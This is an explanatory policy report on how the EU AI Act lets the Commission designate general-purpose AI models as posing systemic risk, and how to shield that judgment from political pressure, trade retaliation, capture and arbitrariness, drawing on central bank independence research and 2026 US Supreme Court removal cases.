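# Insulating discretionary AI model designation from political and trade pressure

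## What is discretionary designation of an AI model, and what could distort it?

Discretionary designation is an authority's formal decision, based on its judgment of listed criteria, to place a named firm, service or product in a class with extra legal duties. The main example for artificial intelligence is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act reserves its heaviest duties on model developers for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do a wide range of tasks and are capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. Most models enter this class because the computation used to train them exceeds a set threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also use its own judgment to designate a model below the threshold. The AI Office, part of the Commission's staff, handles day-to-day supervision.

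Because the decision rests on judgment, governments, trading partners and companies all have reason to try to influence it. The authority can also decide badly without outside pressure.

### Why a number is not enough

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, two and a half times as many.

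Regulators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2024, pointed out that compute correlates with capability, that developers can calculate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommended using it as an initial filter, followed by further scrutiny.

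A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, according to a company report cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Yet DeepSeek's follow-up model, R1, reached the top five of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better answer, and the Brussels think tank Bruegel noted that it also did well on more objective tests. In *DeepSeek*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) expected that one of the AI Office's first key decisions of interpretation would be whether the systemic-risk rules cover R1. Developers can also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing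 models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. None of the thresholds the paper surveys count compute used when the model runs.

A compute threshold can also catch models that pose little danger. A developer may use 10^25 operations badly and end up with a mediocre model. More often, the threshold has stayed the same while the frontier has advanced. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The research group Epoch AI had concluded from its own projections that a regulator with a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

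Raising the threshold exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Lawmakers therefore kept the threshold but allowed case-by-case exceptions in both directions. A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that it should be excluded from the class, and the European Commission may add a model that is below it. The preamble, on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, presents this power to add models as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact equal those of models above it.

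An American company might train a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, which outside experts then test and find as capable as models above the compute threshold. The company might disagree or say the comparison is irrelevant. DeepSeek's figures show that such a model is realistic. It is the hard case for the arrangement because it will be designated only if officials in Brussels decide to do so.

### Articles 51 and 52, step by step

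The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two ways a model can enter the class. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks as technology develops.

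*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the company to start the process by notifying the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it reads the law but do not bind companies, place that moment early. Developers allocate computing resources before a large training run, so they should estimate the total before it starts.

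When the company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties still apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. If the company succeeds, its duties end on the day the Commission informs it of the decision, but the Commission may later use its discretion to designate the same model.

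The American company, with its 4 × 10^24 operations, has nothing to notify or rebut, so its model can be designated only if the Commission acts. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Annex XIII*. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used. The others are the kinds of input and output the model handles; its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use; its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users; and the number of registered end-users.

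The annex does not assign weights to these criteria, and it sets a threshold only for the presumption about business users. Under the Act, the Commission "may" designate a model but does not have to. So two officials could agree on every fact about the model and still reach different decisions.

They could even disagree about which models to compare it with. Article 51 requires equivalence to high-impact capabilities, that is, to those of the most advanced models. The preamble's test is equivalence to models that the threshold captures. In 2023 these were nearly the same group. Once tens of models have crossed the threshold, many of them are far from the frontier, and the European Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that changes over time. The American model clearly passes the preamble's looser test. Whether it passes the stricter, binding test in Article 51 depends on how many of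 the top-ranked models count as "most advanced".

If the Commission designates the model, the duties begin when it informs the company. The company may ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". This procedure suits a model that the rest of the field has overtaken, but a company that thinks the decision was wrong from the start has to go to the EU's courts. If the Commission maintains the designation, the company can ask again after another six months. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class.

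Only designation under Annex XIII is based entirely on the Commission's judgment. Article 52 also contains a kind of designation that enforces the numerical threshold. If a company crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model anyway. The duties then apply retroactively from the day the model met the condition, and the company risks a fine for the failure.

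### What follows from designation

Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Open-source models lose their exemption from the documentation duties once they are classified as having systemic risk.

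The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculated that the maximum would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings in urgent cases, if it finds that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

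The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models already in the systemic-risk class, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was also looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews described as the first test of enforcement in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

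By early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of the Commission designating a model by judgment alone. The power is so new that this is weak evidence about whether the Commission is willing to use it.

No other jurisdiction appears to have a matching power. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) observes that several laws define the models they cover by compute. Most of these laws rely on that definition alone. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for instance, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and has a state department recommend changes to the definitions. Such a change would apply to every developer rather than single out a model.

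Discretionary designation has a forerunner in finance. After the 2008 crisis, governments wanted closer supervision of any firm whose failure could bring down others, and size alone was a poor guide to which firms those were. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a list of globally systemic banks. The list is based on scores calculated from measured indicators, but supervisors may also use their judgment to add a bank. In the United States, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 and let it place individual nonbank financial companies under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Finance therefore has a record of such decisions and the disputes over them, which AI regulation lacks.

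### Four distortions

Domestic political direction occurs when the politicians who oversee the authority decide a case on grounds outside the criteria. Suppose the model came from a French or German start-up instead of an American one, and a head of government phoned the Commission's president to ask for the case to be dropped. Elected politicians are entitled to write the criteria, but that does not entitle them to exempt a company through a private call.

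A foreign government has no authority over the Commission, but it can punish the EU economically for a Commission decision. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An official deciding whether to designate an American model would have to expect the same reaction, and any retaliation could hurt carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with AI.

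Capture is a slower process in which a regulated or otherwise interested group durably shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. For example, large developers would have captured the AI Office if, after years of supplying it with tests and experts, they had taught it to measure risk only in ways that suited them. One successful lobbying meeting would not count as capture. A campaign group or a profession with a stake in the rules could also capture a regulator.

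An arbitrary decision lacks adequate reasons or evidence, or treats similar cases differently without justification. For example, the Commission might designate only one of two models that have the same compute, test results and number of users, and never explain why. A small staff working in a hurry could make such a decision without any outside interference.

Independence alone does not correct this last distortion. Legal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal, a separate budget and a ban on taking instructions. Actual independence is how far an authority decides without outside direction in practice. Both can help protect against political direction and trade threats, and to some degree against capture. Neither ensures that an authority has good reasons for its decisions, and officials who are protected from dismissal may feel less need to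 explain them.

All four can lead the Commission to designate a model wrongly or to wrongly leave one undesignated. Trade threats push mostly towards inaction, but a Commission in the middle of a tariff dispute might also designate an American model to gain leverage. Captured regulators might spare the incumbents, or might designate a cheaper rival's model at the incumbents' request. Wrongful inaction is harder to notice. If the Commission wrongly designates a model, the company receives a decision it can challenge in court, but if it wrongly leaves a model alone, there may be no decision, and the people whom the model puts at risk may never learn that anyone considered designating it.

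A designation power is credible when companies expect the authority to designate models that meet the criteria, and only those models. Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders that the regime's credibility depended on "penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Credibility also requires companies to expect that models that don't meet the criteria won't be designated. A developer that expects designation whatever its model can do has no more reason to heed the criteria than one that never expects it.

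## Why take such a decision away from elected politicians?

A government can sincerely want companies to expect designation whenever a model meets the criteria, yet decline to designate when a real case arises. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that is best to announce is no longer best once people have acted on the announcement. It is the main economic argument for giving certain decisions to officials whom politicians cannot direct. Most of the theory and nearly all of the evidence come from monetary policy, where central banks set interest rates to control inflation.

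### A promise that is best to make but not to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrated the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses are built, the government should protect them with dams. The government announces that it will build no dams. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will change its mind once there are homes to protect, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

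The formal version has two periods. People act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. In the second period, a government that picks the best policy for that moment treats those earlier actions as fixed. It therefore leaves out the effect of its expected policy on people's earlier actions, multiplied by what those actions are worth to society. Deciding case by case is optimal only if that product is zero. The government in this argument is well informed and means well. Kydland and Prescott would deny policymakers discretion, but their reason is "not that they are stupid or evil".

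Designation has the same structure if developers decide how carefully to build a model partly by whether they expect designation. Designation requires a developer to test the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft. Much of this is easier during training than afterwards, so a developer that expects designation will start early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these early precautions avert harm worth 40. Once the model exists, designating it averts only 12 more, and the developer's home country retaliates with tariffs that cost 15. The government therefore declines to designate the model, which saves 3. Developers foresee this and skip the precautions, so society loses the benefit of 40.

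Any cost above 12 that falls on the day of the decision, such as a company cancelling an investment, would have the same effect as the tariffs.

### Rules, reputation and delegation

Kydland and Prescott's own remedy was to use rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The AI Act's compute threshold is close to what they had in mind. A politician who wanted to spare a company above the threshold would have to find grounds for an exception or raise the threshold for everyone. But the threshold misses models like the one trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, and somebody has to use judgment for those.

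*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) examined whether reputation could substitute for a rule, using a simple formula. Inflation of π percent costs society (a/2)π², while each point of inflation above what people expected brings a benefit of b, for instance through lower unemployment. Take a = 1 and b = 2. If people expect zero inflation and get it, the cost is 0. If they expect zero and the government produces 2%, society has a net gain of 2. But people who understand the government's temptation expect 2% from the start, so 2% inflation surprises nobody and society bears a cost of 2 with no benefit.

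In their model, people who have been fooled once expect 2% inflation in the next period, which leaves the government worse off by 2. A government that values the next period at 90% of the present counts that loss as only 1.8, less than the 2 it gains by cheating, so it cheats. Concern for its reputation can still make it keep a weaker promise, in this example inflation of about 0.1%. If the government values the next period at only half of the present, as it might shortly before an election, the best promise it can keep is about 0.7%.

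Reputation would probably be a weaker check on designation than on interest-rate decisions. A central bank decides on interest rates several times a year, and everyone sees the result. A regulator might face only one or two doubtful models a year, and outsiders may never hear of a case it dropped.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can gain by delegating monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does, because people then expect low inflation and get it. But after a large supply shock, such as a sudden jump in oil prices, the banker holds inflation down when society would rather protect jobs, so employment varies more than it should. Rogoff showed that the ideal central banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on stabilizing inflation.

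In the designation example, the equivalent is an authority that counts retaliation at one third of its true cost. If tariffs would cost 15, the authority counts them as 5, which is less than the benefit of 12, so it designates. If they would cost 30, it counts them as 10 and still designates, causing an immediate net loss to society of 18.

| | Retaliation costs 15 | Retaliation costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
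| Further harm that designation averts | 12 | 12 |
| True net result on the day | −3 | −18 |
| Government's choice | Declines | Declines |
| Retaliation as the authority counts it | 5 | 10 |
| Authority's choice | Designates | Designates |
| Result including precautions worth 40 | 37 | 22 |

Both totals are better than the zero that society gets from a government that always declines. The authority gives way only when retaliation costs more than 36, so the most it can lose at the time of the decision is 24, which is less than the 40 it protects. An authority that ignored retaliation would have no such limit. It would accept tariffs costing 100 to avert harm worth 12, losing 88 to protect precautions worth 40. Rogoff argued for a finite weight for the same reason, in a different setting.

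The result depends heavily on the precautions being worth 40. If the threat of designation led to precautions worth only 2, the authority would lose 3 to gain 2 even in the milder case, and society would do better to leave the decision with the government.

### Evidence from monetary policy

Governments have tried delegation on a large scale. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, scored central bank laws in 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found a continuing trend towards independence. Otmar Issing, former chief economist of the European Central Bank, attributes the wave of reforms around 1990 to the many studies linking independence to low inflation, though he notes that the price rises after 2020 were a sharp exception (Issing (2026), *Independence of the central bank*).

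The best-known early study, Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared only sixteen rich countries. It found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. It found little evidence that political control affected growth, real interest rates, or the level or variability of unemployment. Rogoff's theory implies that independence makes employment less stable, so independence appeared to have fewer drawbacks than the theory predicts.

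Many similar studies followed, and researchers and journals may have favoured those that found an effect. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 of them in a meta-regression, which treats each study's estimate as a data point and tests what explains the differences. It found significant publication bias, but a genuine effect of independence on inflation remained after allowing for that bias. Another version of the meta-analysis adds that simple comparisons of independence and inflation suffer from omitted variables because they control for nothing else. A study of only sixteen countries can control for few other factors.

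More recently, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, tracked 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They compared countries that made large reforms with countries that had similar monetary histories but did not reform. They counted a reform as large if it raised the central bank's legal independence score by more than 4.6 percentage points. Large reforms reduced excess money growth, meaning money growth beyond the growth of the real economy, by about 2 to 3 percent. The effect took around ten years to appear in full and was still visible after twenty.

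Two of their other results limit what a new authority could expect. Reforms had no significant effect in autocracies, and the benefits came mainly from reforms before 2001. Their main outcome is also money growth rather than inflation, and they cite research suggesting that the link between the two has weakened, especially in advanced economies.

### The problem of inferring cause

A country with an independent central bank may have low inflation for some other reason. Romelli (2022), in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, studied 154 countries and found that reforms tend to follow periods of high inflation. Unusually high inflation often falls even without a reform, so comparing inflation before and after a reform can give the reform too much credit. But if the countries with the worst inflation are the ones that reform, comparing countries at one moment can make independence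 look useless.

A third factor may also produce both central bank independence and low inflation. Romelli gives the example of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, whose 1957 statute reflected strong public aversion to inflation after periods of hyperinflation. Such voters might have got low inflation even from a bank under government control. The US Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* likewise says the early studies may have found "only the proximate reason for low inflation, not the ultimate reason".

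Jung and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by isolating the part of each reform that pressure from neighbours explains. Countries tend to reform when others in their region already have independent central banks. The method works only if neighbours' central bank independence does not affect a country's inflation in any other way, which is a strong assumption for countries that trade with each other and often go through the same crises.

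*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) studies only one central bank, the US Federal Reserve. Drechsel searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, including 160 under Richard Nixon and 6 under Bill Clinton. The number of contacts does not measure pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession, so Drechsel relied on an episode with a well-documented motive. Nixon wanted easier money before the 1972 election and met the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

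In the statistical model, Drechsel defines pressure as a combination of more contacts, lower interest rates and higher prices, and assumes that pressure was the main cause of the spike in contacts in late 1971. Drechsel estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7% over the following decade. Drechsel found little sign that output rose, and unemployment did not change.

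The definition of pressure includes rising prices, so the direction of the effect is partly an assumption, but its size and persistence are estimated from the data. The system of fixed exchange rates was also breaking down in 1971, which could also have raised prices. Drechsel checked this by estimating a general inflationary shock for that year without the data on contacts, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s left the main result much the same.

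This is probably the most direct evidence that political interference does damage. It is much weaker evidence that a statute prevents interference, because the Fed's governors had essentially the same legal protection from dismissal under Nixon as under Clinton. Nixon was not a rare case. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, conclude from recent research that political pressure often leads central banks to change policy, and that populist governments are not the only ones to apply it.

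Whether a legal reform helps also depends on the country. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argued that reform achieves little where politicians can easily undermine it or where checks already prevent bad policy. Reform could still help in the EU despite its strong courts, because a trade threat would mostly lead to inaction, which courts are less likely to review.

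### Where the analogy with central banks breaks down

Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so anyone can compare it with the central bank's target, and Jung and colleagues can use the gap to measure the bank's credibility. A designation authority has no comparable number, because nobody observes the harm that a designation averted. If a designated model causes no disaster, the duties may have worked or the model may have been harmless all along.

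This makes it hard for outsiders to tell an authority that gives retaliation a third of its full weight from one that ignores it, or from one that designates a cheap rival to please established companies. It also rules out an alternative to Rogoff's proposal. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a central bank with ordinary priorities and a suitably low inflation target can, under some conditions, do better than Rogoff's banker, because it avoids the extra swings in employment. Lawmakers could set a designation authority a target number of designations, but that would reward it for designating models whether or not they were dangerous.

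An interest rate applies to the whole economy, whereas a designation imposes duties on a named company. That company has a lot at stake and can hire lawyers and lobbyists, while the people the model endangers are scattered. Politicians would therefore hear mostly from the company, which strengthens the case for keeping the decision away from them. Because a designation singles out one company, the authority also needs to give that company a hearing and reasons, which a central bank does not owe every borrower when it raises rates.

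The evidence from central banks also concerns pressure from a country's own politicians. An American president who threatens European carmakers is not trying to win a European election and cannot appoint or dismiss the European officials who make the decision. A protected authority may resist such threats better or worse than the Fed resisted Nixon, and studies of inflation cannot show which.

Developers' behaviour is the least certain part of the analogy. A believable threat of designation might lead a developer to take precautions, but it might equally lead it to delay its European release or keep its number of European business users just below the level at which the law presumes high reach. Some of those responses would reduce risk in Europe, and others would only move it elsewhere. Developers may also take the same precautions without the threat, for commercial reasons or because another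 country requires them. No one has estimated the real equivalent of the 40.

### Which parts of the decision suit officials?

The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini studied the more general question of which tasks a society should give to politicians and which to bureaucrats in their two-part paper *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007 and 2008). In their theory, politicians want to win the next election, while bureaucrats want to prove their competence to their profession and future employers. Bureaucrats are preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, and where time inconsistency is a problem or powerful interests have a lot at stake. Politicians are preferable where the public's wishes may change, where one policy has to fit with others, or where the losers need compensation.

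Designation has some features that suit officials and others that suit politicians. Comparing a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models is technical work, and the companies involved have billions at stake, which are both reasons to give the job to officials. But an authority that designates a model during a trade dispute also affects tariff negotiations, and only a government with a budget and a trade policy can compensate the farmers or carmakers hurt by the retaliation.

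In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues on grounds of democratic legitimacy that a legislature should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if it can state a clear objective, the public's preferences are reasonably settled, and politicians would otherwise struggle to keep their commitment. The agency should also not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

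Price stability comes closer to meeting these conditions than AI risk does. Central banks do affect who gains and loses, and Issing's recent paper discusses whether they give too much power to unelected technocrats. But legislatures gave most of them an objective that people can recognise. "Systemic risk" is a looser objective. Because the Annex XIII criteria have no weights, two competent officials could disagree simply because one worries more about rare catastrophes, and they could not use their expertise to determine who was right.

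The same objection applies to the one-third weight in the example, which means counting a carworker's lost income at a third of its value. In Rogoff's theory, society deliberately appoints someone with unusual priorities because it has worked out that everyone will benefit. In practice, the weight might just reflect the appointed officials' own beliefs. A parliament may reasonably decide that Europe should bear some economic punishment to make its AI rules credible, but officials who make that choice on the public's behalf have a much weaker claim to obedience.

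The best argument for elected officials therefore supports giving them the general choices: which harms count, how much risk is acceptable, and whether retaliation is a legitimate reason to spare a company. The authority would then decide whether a particular model meets the criteria. The AI Act partly follows this division. None of the criteria in Annex XIII concerns trade, so an official who is only assessing a model against the annex has no reason to consider tariffs. But the Commission is free not to designate a model that qualifies. Lawmakers left whoever handles the case to make the hardest value judgment, which is whether fear of tariffs is an acceptable reason not to designate.

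Elected officials could also keep a power to overrule the authority. If they could use it quietly, the original problem would return, since they would save 3 by sparing the company and developers would foresee this. Suppose instead that they had to overrule it in public, and that doing so caused them political damage equal to 10. They would let the designation stand if retaliation caused a loss of 15, since overruling would save only 3, but they would step in if the loss were 30, since overruling would then save 18. This gives society some protection against Rogoff's extreme case. But a foreign government could do the same calculation, and would know that it had to threaten a loss of more than 22.

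Delegation also requires a way to hold the authority to its task. Eijffinger and de Haan argue that central banks' accountability should include sanctions for missing the objectives in their mandate, and object that people often equate it with transparency. A parliament could sanction a central bank that let inflation run far above target for years. It would rarely know whether an AI authority's decision had prevented any harm, so it would usually have to judge the reasons given for each decision.

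## What protects a central bank, and does it cover decisions about single firms?

A government that dislikes an official's decisions can dismiss the official, wait to appoint someone friendlier, cut the budget or give orders. Central bank laws contain safeguards against all four, and an authority that designates AI models could borrow them. But legislators designed most of these safeguards to protect decisions about interest rates, and they work less well for decisions about individual firms.

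### The devices and the pressure each one blocks

Long, staggered terms slow down a government that wants to fill a board with allies. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president who could fill only those seats would need about seven years to appoint a majority of four. Governors often resign early, so presidents usually need less time. At the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, members of the Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so they have no reason to please whoever decides on reappointments. The Fed's chair has more reason to do so, because the chair's four-year term is renewable.

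For-cause removal stops a government from dismissing an official over an unwelcome decision. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), on whether the president could dismiss a Fed governor, the Supreme Court majority explained that a weak version protects governors little, because they would vote knowing that any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal.

In the euro area, the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over the removal of central bank governors. In 2018 Latvia barred the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a bribery investigation. The Court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct. A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023, so the protection also helps officials who deserve to be removed.

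A central bank with its own income does not have to ask a parliament for money. The Fed lives mainly on interest from the bonds it holds and sets its own budget, so a Congress angered by a rate rise cannot respond by cutting the Fed's staff.

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars the ECB, the national central banks and their decision-makers from seeking or taking instructions from EU institutions, national governments or "any other body". This ban would presumably cover instructions from the US government. The article also commits EU institutions and member governments not to try to influence the banks' decision-makers, but this commitment does not bind the United States, so US threats would not breach it.

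Central banks have a narrow mandate and a duty to report on it. The ECB's main objective is price stability. It must publish an annual report, and its president regularly answers questions in the European Parliament. In Britain, when inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor of the Bank of England must explain why in a public letter. A narrow mandate lets officials refuse a favour by saying the law does not allow it, and public hearings give politicians a legitimate place to complain.

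### Choosing the goal and choosing the instrument

Economists distinguish between independence in choosing a goal and independence in choosing the instrument to reach it. The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. The ECB has more freedom. The EU treaty makes price stability the ECB's goal, but the ECB itself defined this as 2% inflation.

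British law also lets elected politicians override the Bank, but they must do so publicly and risk political damage. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can give the Bank directions on monetary policy through an order that it must lay before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it.

For AI designation, the criteria correspond to the goal, and the decision about a particular model corresponds to the instrument. The European Commission has some control over both. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, and it can update them unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. An authority modelled on the Bank of England would only apply the criteria.

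None of these arrangements guarantees independence in practice, as Nixon's pressure on Burns showed. Turkey's central bank law grants the bank absolute autonomy, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

### Supervisors have less protection

Many central banks also supervise banks. They judge whether a particular bank is sound, and can order it to raise capital or give up a line of business. This work resembles AI designation more closely than setting interest rates does, because each decision applies to a named firm. The ECB both sets interest rates and supervises banks, under different rules.

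| | ECB interest rates | ECB bank supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU treaties | A Council regulation of 2013 |
| What it takes to change the rules | Ratification by every member state | A unanimous vote of member governments |
| Term of the person in charge | Eight years, not renewable | Five years, not renewable |
| Source of money | The ECB's own capital and operations | Fees from the banks it supervises |
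| Who may question that person | Mainly the European Parliament | The European Parliament, euro-area finance ministers and national parliaments |

The gap is modest because the regulation repeats the ban on instructions and a unanimous vote is hard to get. Still, politicians have more access to the supervisors and a better excuse for wanting it, since taxpayers may have to pay when a bank fails.

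In 2022 both candidates for British prime minister, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak, wanted to give ministers more power to intervene in financial regulators' decisions. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, replied in an open letter that regulatory independence was vital to the country's "international standing", according to The Independent's *Andrew Bailey*. The government dropped the plan that November.

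A committee of twelve sets US interest rates. Its members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors and five presidents of the regional reserve banks, which belong to private commercial banks. Only the governors are responsible for supervision. A US president with four allies among the governors would therefore control the Fed's regulation but be three votes short of a majority on interest rates.

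The post of vice chair for supervision, the Fed's top supervisory job, is also easier to attack than a governor's seat. Michael Barr gave up the post in February 2025 to avoid a dispute over it with the new administration. He stayed on as a governor, so he kept his vote on interest rates but lost the leading role in supervision.

An executive order that President Trump signed in the same month, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), explicitly exempts the Fed's conduct of monetary policy but covers its supervision and regulation of financial institutions. For that part of its work, the Fed must submit significant regulations to a White House office before publishing them, and its chair must regularly consult the White House on policies and priorities.

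The order also lets the White House budget office stop independent agencies from spending their appropriations on particular activities. The Fed's own income helps protect it from this, because that income doesn't depend on appropriations. But another clause makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on officials throughout the executive branch. This could matter a great deal for decisions about single firms. If a statute let officials designate a company that posed "systemic risk", the president could settle a particular case by defining that term, without mentioning the company.

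### Two Supreme Court rulings on the same day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided how far Congress may protect such officials from dismissal. The first case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. By law, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, saying instead that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

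The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on for decades when creating independent commissions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it.

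The majority found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, when it investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and when it sues them in court. Writing rules counts because Congress left the FTC to define very abstract terms, such as "unfair" practices. An American body that decided what "systemic risk" means and applied it to named AI developers would almost certainly be exercising the same kind of power. Congress could create such a body but could not protect its members from dismissal.

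The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 Trump announced Cook's dismissal over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the lawsuit continued.

The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor. Those reasons must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Before dismissal, the governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet this requirement.

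The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, or whether they would justify removal if they were. Trump may try again to remove Cook after giving her a proper chance to respond. The ruling therefore makes it harder to remove a governor on an invented pretext, but it does not guarantee Cook the job until 2038.

The Court exempted the Fed from the rule in *Slaughter* because of the Fed's history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that the president did not control, and the majority saw the Fed as their successor in keeping monetary policy out of politics. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the early banks regulated nobody, whereas the Fed can fine banks $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements. He also listed the Fed's power to regulate nonbank financial companies, which applies to a company once FSOC designates it.

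Thomas's objection exposes a weakness in the ruling, because the historical argument applies much better to monetary policy than to regulation. In a footnote, the majority upheld the Fed's structure "with its existing enforcement authorities", but declined to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also in dissent, asked whether all the existing powers are sufficiently connected to monetary policy, and whether any that are not survive only because they already exist. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) also treats the extent of the Fed's protected executive power as an open question.

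For now, a president cannot dismiss a Fed governor over interest rates or over the treatment of a bank, because the removal rule protects the person in both jobs. But if Congress gave the Fed the job of designating AI models, it could not safely assume that the protection would extend to that job, because few regulatory powers are further from monetary policy.

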